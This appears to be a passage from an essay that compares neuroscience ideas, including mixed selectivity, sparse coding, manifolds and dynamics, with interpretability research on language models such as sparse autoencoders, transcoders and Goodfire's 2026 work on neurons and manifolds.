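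Messy tuning in single neurons is therefore a reason to test groups of neurons in artificial networks too. It does not show that the right group is a whole layer, or that the right description is a direction or a manifold.

### Why mixed selectivity is not superposition

Messy artificial neurons also led researchers to the idea of superposition, which is different from mixed selectivity in the brain. Mixed selectivity describes how one neuron responds to several variables, while superposition concerns how many features a layer holds and how their directions overlap. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must respond to several of them, but a neuron can also respond to several features without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways this can happen: perpendicular features may not line up with the neurons, a network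 may represent features nonlinearly, or it may build a representation without separate features.

Nonlinear mixed selectivity adds dimensions, which helps linear readouts, whereas superposition fits many features into fewer dimensions, which makes linear readouts worse.

The smallest example stores two features in one number, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂, where neither feature is ever negative. If only one is present, the sign of *h* shows which, so ReLU(*h*) recovers *f*₁ and ReLU(−*h*) recovers *f*₂. If both are present, they partly cancel. Shi and colleagues report that as the features become rarer, this kind of readout explains nearly all the variance of both, while no linear readout can explain more than half of either.

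High-dimensional activity in the prefrontal cortex is not evidence of superposition there. Rigotti and colleagues found that a few task variables were spread over many dimensions, whereas superposition requires many features to share a few dimensions.

To separate features in superposition, a researcher needs a dictionary with more directions than the layer has dimensions, while perpendicular features need only a new set of axes. A nonlinear mixture may not need untangling, since the next stage may use the mixture itself.

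### What sparse coding explained in the brain

Sparse dictionary learning, the main tool for untangling superposition, came from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to reconstruct small patches of natural photographs by adding up a few patterns from a learned dictionary. Their objective penalized both inaccurate reconstructions and the use of many patterns, much as a sparse autoencoder's does. The model learned edges at particular positions and angles, like the receptive fields of the cells Hubel and Wiesel studied.

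Interpretability researchers kept the method of sparse coding but changed what the dictionary entries represent. Each of Olshausen and Field's patterns corresponded to a cell, so their theory explained the tuning of single neurons, and physiologists could compare it with recordings. Interpretability researchers instead use sparse autoencoders to find features that the neurons are thought to mix together, and the directions in the dictionary need not match any part of the network. The success of sparse coding in the visual cortex is therefore not evidence that those directions are real, and if anything it supports treating the single neuron as the unit of representation.

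*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a closer equivalent of the physiologists' check. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to compute an MLP layer's output from its input. Many transcoder features turned out to be effectively single neurons. The remaining features varied between training runs and did not match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input, but they included many additional interpretable concepts.

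In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that sparse coding should work in artificial networks. They assume that hidden variables, such as the presence of an elephant, generate the data. If training reaches its optimum and every variable matters to the task, a network trained to classify should represent these variables linearly. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, then gives conditions under which sparse coding can recover them. Because nobody knows the true variables, the last step is to measure how well people can interpret the result. In one study they review, people picked out the word that did not belong in a group 57% of the time with ordinary word embeddings and 71% of the time with sparse versions.

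An image network illustrates the linear part of the argument. Its activations for an elephant plus its activations for a pink ball were close to its activations for a picture containing both. The same held for photographs of a dog and a cat.

The recovery step has trouble with circular features. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle, with coordinates cos θ and sin θ. Any other pair of perpendicular axes in the same plane fits them equally well, and the average penalty |cos θ| + |sin θ| is the same for every pair. The data therefore determine the plane but not two special directions within it. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues cite a result that individual features can be unstable across separately trained sparse autoencoders while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible.

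### Low dimension and dynamics

Many neuroscientists hoped that a low-dimensional description would reveal the variables a circuit uses. There was already reason to doubt this in brains, where simple tasks and smooth activity lower the dimension by themselves, and there is more reason to doubt it in language models. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) observe that neuroscientists assume fewer underlying factors than neurons, while sparse autoencoders are designed to find more, which makes an autoencoder in some ways the opposite of a dimension-reduction method. A low-dimensional shape usually appears only after a researcher has picked a concept and averaged away everything else, so it cannot reveal a variable the researcher had not already chosen.

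Addition in Llama 3.1 8B shows how the shape of a representation could mislead researchers about the computation that uses it. According to Shilov and colleagues, Sheridan Feucht and co-workers found 28 neurons in layer 18 that add in base 10, and the model uses them for questions about months, weekdays and hours as well as for plain sums. These neurons fall into groups that follow waves of different periods, so the computation has a geometry of its own, but nobody could have inferred base 10 from the circle on which months lie in many language models. That circle suggests instead that a model computes "four months after November" by moving around a cycle of twelve.

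Low-dimensional structure in a language model should meet three conditions to be useful evidence. The search that found the variable should not have started with it. The shape should stand out more clearly in the real data than in suitable surrogate data. Changing the position along the shape should also change the model's output as predicted.

The dynamical account of motor cortex depends on something that transformers lack. In a brain the same connections act at every moment, so one rule can describe how each state leads to the next. Recurrent artificial networks work the same way, and the argument carries over to them directly. In a transformer, layer ℓ changes the residual stream **x** of a token by

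**x**ₗ₊₁ = **x**ₗ + *F*ₗ(**x**ₗ, earlier tokens),

with *l* standing for the layer. This looks like one step of a dynamical system, but *F* has different weights in every layer. Attention also brings in information from earlier tokens, so the token's present state does not determine its next one. In one prompt that Shilov and colleagues tested, malware disguises itself as "Delta.exe", and the model later has to repeat the name. A state-space plot of the later token alone would leave out where the name comes from.

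A dynamical account might still suit long stretches of text. Sarfati and colleagues found that a model's predictions took about 300 tokens to narrow after a sudden change in a list of numbers. This narrowing looks like a state evolving under a rule. Researchers could test this by checking whether the state at one token and the next number together predict the following state as well as the full history does. Where they don't, the connections between layers and tokens explain more than the trajectory does.

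### Stability across individuals

Different monkeys showed nearly the same neural trajectories after alignment, which some researchers took as a sign that the population is the real level of representation. The comparison is cleaner in artificial networks, but the results do not favour one level. Shilov and colleagues mention families of neurons shared by separately trained versions of GPT-2. Hu and colleagues cite circuits whose algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed.

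Agreement between models can also come from shared word statistics, just as agreement between the monkeys could come from their shared task. With models, researchers can separate the causes by changing either the training text or the architecture while keeping the other the same.

Researchers must train a sparse autoencoder, which adds a source of variation that an electrode does not have. If two autoencoders trained on the same model learn different directions, the difference comes from training the autoencoders. Good scores on standard evaluations cannot replace checking that the directions are stable across training runs, since Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. Stability thus carries over as a minimum requirement, but it cannot by itself identify the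 real unit, because a model's neurons are stable simply by being the same neurons each time.

### Levels and inference

He and colleagues recommend that interpretability researchers borrow the three levels of analysis that David Marr proposed for vision. In a cash register, the computation is adding prices, the algorithm may be adding decimal digits and carrying, and the implementation may be gears or chips. They place the selectivity of single neurons at the level of implementation and population geometry at the level of the algorithm. They argue that interpretability researchers have concentrated on implementation and neglected the question of what a model's behaviour is for.

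The computational level is in one respect easier to study in artificial networks, because engineers write down the training objective, while neuroscientists have to infer what a brain region is for. But the scheme fixes in advance how neurons and manifolds are related. A list of the 28 addition neurons and the waves they follow describes both an algorithm and its implementation. Researchers have to determine case by case whether a few neurons or a population pattern better explains an algorithm.

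The first principle of Hu and colleagues' method is to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should test whether the population can perform the same function without it, and one who finds a population pattern should test whether a few neurons are enough. This advice transfers well to artificial networks because it does not depend on any fact about brains.

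Experiments on brains also show that the effect of disabling a part can differ from the part's normal role. Suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing at once, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to that region. The sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream, so it exaggerates the region's importance. In language models, removing an attention head can instead understate its importance, because later components partly compensate for the loss.

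### Goodfire's manifolds and Goodfire's neurons

The argument that tuned units and manifolds are compatible carries over most completely, because it follows from the mathematics of tuning curves and so holds for any network. In a transformer, each MLP neuron has a fixed output vector, so no single neuron can write a circle, but a few neurons with clearly defined roles can. A circle centred on the origin requires at least two neurons if their activations can take both signs, and at least three if the activations can only be positive.

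This is relevant to whether Goodfire contradicted itself in 2026. In May, Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* presented curved shapes as central to how networks represent the world and cited neuroscience research, including Kriegeskorte and Wei's work on neural geometry. In October and November, Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues argued that neurons are the units to study. Matthew Kowal, Owen Lewis and Thomas McGrath co-wrote both the neuron paper and Goodfire's summary of the research on manifolds and autoencoders.

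The neuron papers study the hidden units of MLPs, while much of the manifold work studies the activations that flow between layers. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects no single tool to suit every part of a network. He describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable. For the residual stream, he favours something like a block-sparse featurizer, which finds small groups of directions instead of single ones. For attention, he favours methods that split up the weights.

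Some disagreement remains. Tigges and colleagues list "directions and manifolds in activation space" among the units that researchers might have needed if neurons had lacked identifiable roles, as though the two were alternatives. Cammarata objects to studying a network through a second, trained model, the method Bhalla and colleagues used to look for manifolds. If neurons tile a manifold as dictionary directions do, labeling each neuron correctly would still not show how their patches of the manifold fit together.

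Shilov and colleagues made a first measurement of how much small groups of neurons can explain. Groups of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. The remaining prompts may involve computations spread over many neurons, or the search may have missed the groups responsible.
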